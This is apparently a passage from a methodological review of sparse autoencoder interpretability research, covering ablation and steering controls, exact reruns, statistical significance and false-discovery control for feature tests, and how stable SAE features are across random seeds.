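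Zero is a more natural value for an SAE feature than for a neuron, because most features are inactive on most tokens. But setting a feature to zero may still produce an unnatural combination of feature values. If the network never represents John Coltrane without jazz, ablating only the jazz feature creates an activation the network has never processed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a milder ablation that replaces a feature's activation with values drawn at random from those it takes on other inputs. One version does this only on tokens where the feature is already active. These replacements keep each feature within its usual range, but they don't preserve the relationships between features.

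It is hard to say how often edits produce unnatural activations. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the steering edits lay almost entirely outside the directions in which their small groups of prompts differed. This is weak evidence that the edits were unnatural, because a new, ordinary prompt would probably also shift activations almost entirely outside those directions.

Ablation can also mislead because the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct may contain some of the same concept as the ablated feature. Experimenters usually leave this error in place, for the reasons given in the first section. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that SAEs can underestimate how active a feature is, or miss it altogether. If an activation contains 2.5 units of a direction and the SAE's estimate is 2, ablation leaves half a unit for later layers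 to use. A weak effect could then mean either that the network doesn't depend on the feature or that half a unit is enough to preserve the network's behavior.

### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described this problem for subspace patching, in which experimenters copy an activation's component along one direction from one run into another. For example, suppose a network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The first hidden number tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third determines the output.

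Patching the part of an x = 3 run along the direction (1, 1, 0) into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. Ablation is just as misleading. Removing the part of (1, 0, 1) along this direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero. The direction tracks the input perfectly and appears to control the output completely, but it doesn't include the third hidden number, which produces the output in every normal run.

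Patching the first two numbers separately would reveal the illusion, because neither patch would have any effect. Nothing uses the first number, and the second is zero in both runs.

Researchers disagree about how much this problem matters. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that good explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and that the illusions Makelov's team found in real models came from how the team had trained and tested its directions. The danger is probably smaller for SAEs than for methods that search for whichever direction changes the output most. Training an SAE on the activations (x, 0, x) would not favor the direction (1, 1, 0), because the second number never varies. But an experimenter who tries thousands of features and keeps those with the largest effects could bring the problem back, because this is also a search by effect.

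### Steering with random directions

Steering a language model hard enough in almost any direction will change what it writes, so researchers need to compare a feature's effect with the effects of directions unrelated to its label. CRISPR screens use a similar control because cutting DNA can slow a cell's growth whichever gene is cut. Researchers include guides that cut at sites where disrupting the sequence should be harmless.

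*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events, with a random direction as a control. Steering along the random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 points at double that strength. Compared with the random direction at the lower strength, steering towards social events raised the measure by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Without this control, the paper couldn't have separated the effect of its chosen direction from that of a general disturbance. However, it tried only one random direction, and others might have behaved differently.

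*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter comparisons. It steers along the difference between a model's average activations on examples with and without some behaviour. It compares this direction with others of the same length, others computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and others that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by about as much. Across 109 settings, the real directions shifted the behaviour by 0.124 on average, while each comparison group averaged close to zero. Matching the disturbance is the most demanding test, because two edits of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees.

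Ablation needs matched controls too. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines features that seemed to help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine of them reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine control features that were active about as often and as strongly reduced it only to 93.6%. On another task, with a different SAE, the two accuracies after ablation were much closer, at 95.7% and 98.3%.

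These comparisons can show that a direction or set of features matters, but they can't confirm its label. A feature labelled "jazz" might represent music in general or the culture of the 1950s, even if steering with it produces text about jazz and steering with random directions doesn't. To support the narrower label, the experimenter would have to steer with features for those other concepts and check for outputs that fit only the rival labels, such as passages about opera. Even an accurate description of what activates a feature may be a poor guide to its effect on the output (see the previous section).

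### Several explanations at once

Redundancy also makes it too easy to find an explanation. A behaviour is overdetermined if several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components that accounts for a behaviour. They commonly test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same.

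Here, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small and the network treats them identically. A richer intervention is to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the correct circuit, containing both.

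This example is easy because its author knew which interventions to try. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through possible explanations of toy networks and found many incompatible circuits for the same network. Many remained even after they required a circuit to reproduce the behaviour and contain nothing unnecessary. They also found circuits in random networks. Large language models have far more components, so there is little reason to expect only one circuit or set of features to pass such tests.

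Two teams could therefore report different sets of SAE features as sufficient for the same behaviour, and both be right. Neither could claim to have found *the* mechanism without also testing interventions for which the two explanations predict different results.

### What an intervention test needs

Ablating or steering a feature gives evidence about it only when the effect is compared with that of matched random edits. For steering, the random edits should be the same length as the feature's edit and, if possible, disturb unrelated text about as much. For ablation, researchers should compare the feature with randomly chosen features that are active about as often and as strongly. Both tests need many comparisons, because a single random direction or feature may be unusual.

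Steering tests also need to cover several strengths, starting within the range that the feature reaches on ordinary text. *Look Before You Steer* shows that features differ in how much steering they need for the same effect, so testing at only one strength can make a useful feature look inert. An effect that appears only at many times the feature's natural maximum may be useful for controlling the model, but it is poor evidence that the model uses the feature that way without steering. The Golden Gate Bridge result came from steering at ten times the maximum, so it doesn't settle how the model normally uses that feature.

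Finally, researchers need to ablate features jointly before they conclude that one is unimportant. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes removing different subsets of features and checking whether each joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects. Testing every pair is rarely practical, because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. But researchers can first ablate the feature together with others that have similar directions. They can then keep that group ablated and test the remaining features one at a time, as Gong and colleagues did with heads, which takes about two runs per feature on each prompt. If the behaviour survives all these ablations, the evidence that it doesn't depend on the feature is much stronger than after a single ablation, although the search could still have missed a backup made up of several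 features.

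## Exact reruns and statistical significance

A biologist who reports that losing a gene slows growth by 10% usually also reports the number of replicates and a p-value. Replicates are repeats of the experiment, and they show how much the result varies on its own. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the gene had no effect. A biologist who screened 20,000 genes would also correct for multiple tests, because some genes that don't affect growth will look significant by chance. These methods help people avoid mistaking chance for an effect. Rerunning a network exactly removes one kind of chance almost completely, but other kinds remain, and reruns that take little compute create another problem.

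### Where the variation comes from

Biologists distinguish technical replicates, which measure the same sample again, from biological replicates, which use separately grown cultures or different animals. Measuring one culture ten times reduces the error of the instrument, but it gives no information about how other cultures would respond. If σ_b is the standard deviation between cultures and σ_t that of the measurement, then measuring n cultures m times each gives an average with variance

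σ_b²/n + σ_t²/(nm)

For a network, the prompt corresponds to the culture and a rerun to a repeated measurement. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a network's output has no randomness once the input and the intervention are fixed. In that case σ_t is zero and m drops out of the formula. A thousand reruns of one prompt all return the same number, so they contain no more information than a single run. If someone entered them into a standard test as a thousand observations, the standard error would be zero and any nonzero effect would look infinitely significant.

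| Source of variation | How to remove it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The forward pass (the calculation from input to next-token probabilities) | Fix the hardware, software, number format and batch size | Rerun the unedited network |
| Sampled text | Read the probabilities directly, or reuse the same random numbers | Generate several texts per prompt |
| The choice of prompts | Limit the claim to a fixed list of prompts | Use new prompts, preferably from new templates |
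| The analyst's choices | Not possible, since someone has to choose | Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices |

Sampling text adds noise that an experimenter can often avoid by reading the model's probabilities directly. Suppose steering raises the probability of "bridge" as the next word from 0.30 to 0.32. Comparing the probabilities from the two runs gives the difference of 0.02 exactly. Sampling a thousand next words in each condition would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the effect. Researchers have to sample when they study whole passages, because there are too many possible texts to add up their probabilities. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs reduces the noise at first, but less so once the two texts differ by a token, because later tokens are then sampled in different contexts.

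### How exact a rerun is

Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests together in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently when the batch size changes. On a public server, that size depends on how many other people are using it. A language model can therefore give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Many people blame rounding alone, but the forward pass adds its numbers in the same order whenever the batch is the same.

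Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the team replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest of these versions took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation of the same idea.

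Besides batch size, the hardware and the number format can change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that temperature-zero results varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and that the variation nearly disappeared with 32-bit numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Repeated runs in the same format were bit-for-bit identical, but switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. On one model, 19% of maths prompts got a right final answer in one format and a wrong one in the other.

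These differences come from near-ties between the model's top two tokens. Du and colleagues gave 100 maths prompts to a small model, and 59 led to different texts. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the texts diverged. Any edit, however irrelevant, can break a tie, so if ablating a feature changes the text on half of all prompts, the effect might be no larger than that of changing the number format.

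Log-probabilities are a safer measure, but they also shift slightly. Du and colleagues found that a logit typically shifts by about 0.026 between formats. The steering effects in Guo and colleagues' smallest tests were typically far smaller than this, so an experimenter could measure them only by running both conditions in the same format and at the same batch size. Running an "edit" of zero through the same code as the real edit is a good precaution, because any change in the output is then numerical error. With these precautions, researchers can get exact reruns on their own machines, where most SAE work is done because it requires access to the activations.

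### Significance when prompts are nearly free

If the average effect of an ablation is d standard deviations and the n prompts are independent, the usual test statistic is

z = d√n

An effect of 0.001 standard deviations gives z = 0.1 with 10,000 prompts, 1 with a million and 10 with 100 million. The last has a p-value of around 10⁻²³, far smaller than most sciences report, though hardly anyone would care about an effect this small. In a drug trial, an effect usually has to be fairly large to reach significance because patients are expensive, but an experimenter studying a network can make a tiny effect significant by running more prompts for a couple of days.

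The usual null hypothesis, that the effect is exactly zero, is also nearly always false for feature ablations. Ablating a feature changes the activation wherever the feature is active, and this almost certainly changes the later layers' outputs at least slightly. Only a feature that is inactive on every prompt is sure to have zero effect. With enough prompts, a test for any effect therefore mostly separates features that are active on those prompts from features that aren't, which counting activations would also do.

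The size of the effect is more informative. With 100 million independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from 0.0008 to 0.0012 standard deviations, so the effect is clearly real but negligible. Researchers can compare the interval with the smallest effect that would matter for their purpose, or with the effects of matched random features. If a claim covers only a fixed list of prompts, such as one question about the capital of every country, the experimenter can run them all and get an exact average, with no sampling error for a p-value to account for.

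### What the prompts represent

The formula for z assumes independent prompts, but researchers often produce prompts by filling in templates, such as "In [country], people commonly speak". If a feature matters for one sentence built this way, it will probably matter for others too. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. With m prompts per template and a correlation of r between the effects on prompts from the same template, the effective number of prompts is

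n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 10,000 prompts come from 20 templates, 500 from each, and r = 0.1, they give about as much information as 196 independent prompts. Adding more prompts from the same templates barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200. If the 100 million prompts above came from these 20 templates, z would be 0.014 instead of 10.

Guo and colleagues treat their groups of prompts as independent when they calculate confidence intervals. The intervals may be too narrow, because prompts in different groups can share a template, such as sentences about Turkey and Lebanon, which are grouped separately because their answers differ. Guo and colleagues say future work should account for clusters of prompts from the same template.

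Every average also depends on which prompts and interventions it covers, and Asiaee recommends stating both before calculating anything. One of the experiments compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test gave some of these units, in both networks, the values they would have on another image, then checked whether both networks named the same digit. They did in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. More tests would make both figures more precise but would not remove the difference, because the figures measure the effects of different interventions.

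Testing a network on many prompts samples its inputs, not other networks. For a claim about language models in general, the equivalent of a biological replicate is another trained model, so a study of GPT-2 alone has a sample size of one.

### Thirty thousand tests at once

A dictionary of 32,768 features allows 32,768 tests. If none of the features were related to a behaviour, about 1,638 would still have p-values below 0.05. If another 100 features were related to it, and their p-values also fell below 0.05, 94% of the results below that threshold would be false positives.

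The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000015. This keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5%, but it can miss many weaker effects. Researchers who want a shortlist usually control the false-discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of hits that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, they sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target rate, and count the first k as hits. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.06 and 0.5 and a q of 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are hits, while only the first would pass the Bonferroni correction.

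This borrowed standard suits choosing features by association, where there may be only a few thousand labelled texts and chance results are a serious risk. Guo and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg within each task to decide which features FDFI had selected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports weak correlations with sentiment in a network with random weights and says a correction should remove them. But the harder cases, according to the paper, are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. Correcting for multiple tests can't catch these effects because they aren't due to luck.

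### Enkhbayar's knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a different way of controlling false discoveries. The method creates a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with the features and with each other as the originals do, but they contain no extra information about the label. A regression then predicts the label from the originals and the knockoffs together, and each feature receives the score

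W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W at or above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

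Enkhbayar used the model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The dictionary had 32,768 features, too many for the method to handle with so few sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or below. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of highly active features encode information relevant to the task and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

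The 10% target may not hold. The guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff leave the statistics of the data unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest score, for example, was active on only 5% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff of it would almost never be exactly zero, so swapping the two would change the statistics. This mismatch might produce too many false hits or too few. Shuffling the sentiment labels would help check this, since every hit would then be false. A valid procedure with a 10% target should return any hits in no more than one shuffle in ten.

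Even if the guarantee holds, it covers only the 129 hits. The other 383 features may still have real associations, because false-discovery control doesn't limit how many a method misses. The regression also tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511. If a dictionary splits positive sentiment between two nearly identical features, each could fail because the other is present. Enkhbayar interprets the features with the most negative scores as misleading patterns, but the method relies on useless features getting negative scores by chance.

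The results come from one layer of one small model, one task and one random draw of the knockoffs. Enkhbayar describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns but concedes that the method detects association, which doesn't imply that the network uses those features (see the section on ablation and steering).

### Second cohorts and fresh prompts

Genome-wide association studies have a standard threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants. Geneticists still want to see a hit again in a second, separate group of people. The threshold makes chance hits unlikely, but it doesn't help if the sample is biased. If two ancestral groups differ in how often they carry a variant, and also differ in diet, the variant can pass any threshold for a trait that depends on diet, even if it has no effect on the trait.

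Recruiting a second cohort can take years, but an SAE researcher can often generate fresh prompts in minutes, so confirming a result on fresh prompts is a reasonable minimum requirement. In the example where none of the 32,768 features has a real effect, about 1,638 would pass the first test at 0.05, about 82 of those would pass again on fresh prompts, and about 4 would pass a third time. Fresh prompts also correct exaggerated estimates. The largest of the 32,768 estimates would be about four standard errors above zero by chance, but the same feature's estimate on new prompts would average zero.

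Testing more prompts from the same template helps guard against a chance result, but the new prompts share any bias of the first set, just as more volunteers from the same town would. The living room feature that Kantamneni and colleagues studied would have passed on any number of new English texts, but it failed on French ones. For an SAE, the closest equivalent of a second cohort is a set of prompts that someone else wrote, or that come from another source or language.

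### Using the same data twice

Clustering has a version of this problem that fresh data don't solve. If 100 random values from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of one are split into a lower and an upper half, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6. An ordinary t-test will give a t of about 13, even though there is only one group, because the split itself guarantees the difference. Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) solve this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* by calculating the p-value only over datasets in which the algorithm would have produced the same clusters.

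They also show that holding back half the data doesn't help. In the example, splitting another 100 values at the same point would again give a t of about 13, because the same new values are used both to form the groups and to compare them.

SAE researchers can usually avoid this problem. They can pick a feature using one set of prompts, keep the dictionary fixed, and ablate the feature on another set. The new prompts aren't used to choose the feature, and the outcome, a change in the network's output, isn't used to sort the prompts. This works for labels too, provided that the labels don't come from the SAE. But a researcher who defines "jazz texts" as the texts on which a feature is strongly active, and then reports that the feature is more active on jazz texts, has repeated the clustering mistake, and testing on new texts won't reveal it.

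### Stopping when the answer is clear

Because extra prompts are easy to run, researchers may also be tempted to keep sampling until a result becomes significant. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the number of prompts without looking at the results. When there is no effect, someone who checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will get a false positive about 14% of the time. With ten checks, the rate rises to about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false positive is certain eventually.

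Asiaee replaces ordinary confidence intervals with confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence produces an interval after every observation, and there is at least a 95% probability that *all* the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any point. The simplest version has wider intervals, however. With 5,000 observations of a score between 0 and 1, its margin is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for the equivalent interval with a fixed sample size.

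A version based on betting is often much narrower. Suppose a sceptic thinks that ablating a feature is as likely to raise the right answer's probability as to lower it. An experimenter starts with one unit of money and, for each new prompt, bets a quarter of their current money at even odds that the probability will fall. If the sceptic is right, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the probability falls on each of the first 14 prompts, the experimenter has 1.25¹⁴ ≈ 22.7 units and can reject the sceptic's view at the 5% level. An ordinary one-sided test would need only five falls in a row, but the experimenter would have to commit to five prompts beforehand.

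The money in this game is an e-value. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) compares e-values with p-values. Both are valid for a fixed sample size, but only e-values remain valid when the data influence the decision to stop.

Asiaee tried both kinds of sequence on GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Asiaee corrupted each prompt, copied in the outputs of selected attention heads from the intact prompt, and measured how much of the correct name's lead over the other name returned. Copying 13 heads restored 97% of the lead on average. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true average was at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 1,875. Copying three heads restored 96%, and the betting method needed 110 prompts to establish the same lower bound. Since the betting method needs so few prompts, there is little excuse for reporting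 an average without an interval.

Researchers can also oversample the interventions most likely to fail. If they sample one kind five times as often as it occurs in their declared population, they give each of its results a fifth of the weight. This finds failures sooner but can slow confirmation of a good result. In one of Asiaee's tests on the digit network, confirmation took 131 samples instead of 64.

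*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) combines e-values with false-discovery control. Each candidate feature gets an e-value that grows or shrinks as the experimenter compares runs with and without the feature. The hits are the k features with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k e-values are at least m/(kq), m is the number of candidates, and q is the target false-discovery rate. Unlike the standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg, the false-discovery guarantee here holds however the features depend on one another, which is an advantage for overlapping SAE features.

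On the same task in GPT-2 small, Khera tested 89 candidates with a target of 5% and found six hits. By the formula, each hit needed an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six have published descriptions that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs found no hits in the same data, but they test for association while Khera tests the effects of ablation, so this result doesn't show that knockoffs are worse in general. The other 83 features could still be relevant. In Khera's tests on artificial data, the method found features in proportion to the size of their effects, so weaker features may need more prompts. Others may have backups that hide their effects when an experimenter ablates them one at a time.

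### Choices that sampling can't average out

An experimenter has to choose a layer, a measure of output, a reference value for ablation and a steering strength. Three layers, three measures, two reference values and four strengths allow 72 analyses. If there is no real effect, three or four will still be significant at 0.05 on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research groups in neuroscience that reached different results from the same brain scans and research question. Exact reruns don't protect against this, because each group can reproduce its own result perfectly.

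Asiaee measured the agreement between the original digit network and a simplified version in several ways. When swaps were rare, the measures gave similar results. When each unit had a 50% chance of a swap, the agreement was 0.674 by one measure and 0.578 by another, and their confidence sequences didn't overlap. A researcher who reported only one measure would give a precise figure that depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of measure.

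Clinical researchers deal with this by registering their analysis before they see the data, and SAE researchers can easily do the same. Guo and colleagues state which analyses they specified in advance, such as the single ablations, and which they added later, such as the comparison of feature sets. Since the network is still available, others can also rerun the experiment with different choices and check whether the conclusion holds. The dictionary is one of those choices, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends repeating the causal tests every time someone retrains the SAE.

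## Whether features return when the dictionary is retrained

Geneticists want to see a hit again in a second group of people before they trust it. SAE researchers can apply this rule by testing a feature from the same dictionary on new prompts, as in the previous section, or by training a new dictionary from a different random start and checking whether the feature returns. The second test makes little sense for genes, which are in the cell whatever software the geneticist uses. But users of clustering and topic models have long relied on a similar test, because their results can change from one run to the next.

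The random seed is a number that determines an SAE's initial weights. A feature's seed stability is how often the feature reappears when the dictionary is retrained with different seeds.

### Stable clusters and repeatable topics

People often use stability to choose the number of clusters, k, as von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering stability*. They run the algorithm several times for each candidate k and keep the value whose results vary least.

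Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that with large samples, the stability of methods such as k-means depends only on whether a single grouping is best by the algorithm's own measure. Results are unstable when several groupings tie for best. Such ties come from symmetries in the data, which may have nothing to do with the right number of clusters.

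If the data form four tight groups at the corners of a square and k is 2, splitting them into left and right is exactly as good as splitting them into top and bottom, so different samples will give different answers. Stretching the square slightly into a rectangle makes one split the best and k = 2 stable, although there are still four groups. Points spread evenly along a line have no groups, but the best way to cut them into k pieces is always to make the pieces equally long, so every k is stable.

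Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) later showed that a clustering with few points near its boundaries must be stable, but that a stable clustering can still have many points there. The line is an example, because its boundaries run through the middle of the data. Stability therefore can't confirm that clusters are real.

Topic models have the same weakness. The topics that latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) finds depend on its starting values, so *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020) recommends running it several times and keeping the run most similar to the others. In *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018), researchers scored individual topics instead. They fitted 20 topics to 270,000 descriptions of changes to Firefox's code, did this 20 times, sorted the 400 topics into 20 clusters and measured how similar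 the topics in each cluster were.

Neither remedy shows that the topics are correct. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested a topic model on artificial documents generated from known topics. The model found similar topics in every run, but these weren't necessarily the ones used to generate the documents.

### How many features two dictionaries share

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the best-known test of seed stability in SAEs, reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Each SAE lists its features in a different order, so they matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature counts as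 shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

By this rule, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Training more dictionaries raised the share of features with a match only slowly. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

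Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated description scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary pointed in a very different direction and had a vague description about characters inside longer words. Shared features scored higher on average, but anyone who trained only the second SAE could have missed the country-name feature.

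Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the training loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). The seed influences which one training reaches. Ben-David and colleagues studied a different problem, because their theorem is about finding the best solution. Even if one dictionary were better than all others, as the uniqueness theorems require, SAEs could still be unstable because training doesn't find it.

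The percentages also depend heavily on the matching rule. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two dictionaries for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, one trained on 50 million activations and the other on 500 million. The dictionaries shared 18% of their features at a cut-off of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3.

### The reappearance rate

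A single comparison can't distinguish a feature that always returns from one that returns half the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which the 64 largest are active on each token. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order. For each feature i in one dictionary, the team counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

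p̂ᵢ = (number of dictionaries with a match) / 95

This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75, but few features were near the average. The team calls a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 dictionaries) and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

This figure isn't comparable to the much lower 30% for Llama, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a smaller model and a smaller dictionary and ignored the encoder weights. They also let several features match the same one, but this made little difference, since one-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches.

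Stable and unstable features have different descriptions. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% of descriptions for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. For example, one unstable feature is active on words that contain "wr", while one stable feature is active on "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

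### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each kind of feature matters. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so removing equal numbers would have made the comparison unfair. They instead compared removing N randomly chosen stable features with removing 4N unstable ones. By these averages, the unstable set had about 1.6 times as many activations.

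In each condition, they set the chosen features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and ran the later layers on the result. They did this with ten random draws for each N. Removing 4N unstable features only slightly reduced the variance the SAE explained and made the model modestly worse at predicting the next token. Removing N stable features worsened both measures much more.

The later layers received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which is usually a problem (see the first section). Here both conditions shared the error that the SAE makes with no features removed, so that error probably doesn't explain the difference between them. But stable features also reach higher activations, and the factor of four corrects only for how often features are active, so some of the difference may come from removing larger amounts of activation.

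The test also measures averages over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare surname could determine the next token every time the name appears and still have almost no effect on the average. The result is good evidence that unstable features matter less as a group, but little evidence about any particular one.

### Different directions in the same space

When a feature fails to return, the new dictionary may have missed something, or it may have described the same thing with other directions. Consider a dictionary whose three directions are the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another whose directions are

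r₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, r₂ = (2, −1, 2)/3, r₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3

All six directions have length one, and each set spans the three-dimensional space. But the cosine similarity between any r and any axis is either 2/3 or −1/3. Both values are below 0.7, so the matching rule counts every feature as new.

The activation (1, 1, 1) is the sum of one unit along each axis and also equals r₁ + r₂ + r₃. Both dictionaries rebuild it exactly, using three active features whose activations total 3. The two dictionaries have equal totals for every activation that both can rebuild, because the three r directions add up to (1, 1, 1). On these activations, neither the reconstruction loss nor the L1 penalty favours one dictionary over the other.

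Other activations do distinguish the two dictionaries. The axes can rebuild (1, 0, 0) with one feature. The second dictionary can't rebuild it exactly, because it would need −1/3 of r₃ and SAE activations can't be negative. If activations often lay along a single axis, training would tend to favor the axes. The ambiguity is worst when the underlying features rarely occur alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this ambiguity in GPT-2, where the individual unstable features changed with the seed but the region they occupied mostly stayed the same. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one dictionary accounted for the unstable features in another nearly as well as that dictionary's own main dimensions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary also worked about equally well on others.

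That region is large. The team measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions substantially uses. The unstable features used about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's activations, while equally large sets of stable features used about 620. Unstable features are therefore more concentrated than stable ones, but they aren't confined to a few small subspaces as they are in the example.

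Gerasimov and colleagues showed on artificial data that this mechanism can produce unstable features. They created 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight of them. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, even though the dictionaries had found much of the same plane. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

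### Sparsity rules and training data

The choice of sparsity rule has a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Sparsity rule | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
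| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Of the dictionaries in the table, the L1 one was by far the most stable across seeds, but it left the most variance unexplained. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between seeds with an L1 penalty than with the top-k rule. More stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, though. The JumpReLU dictionary explained as much variance as the last top-k one and had a third as many unstable features.

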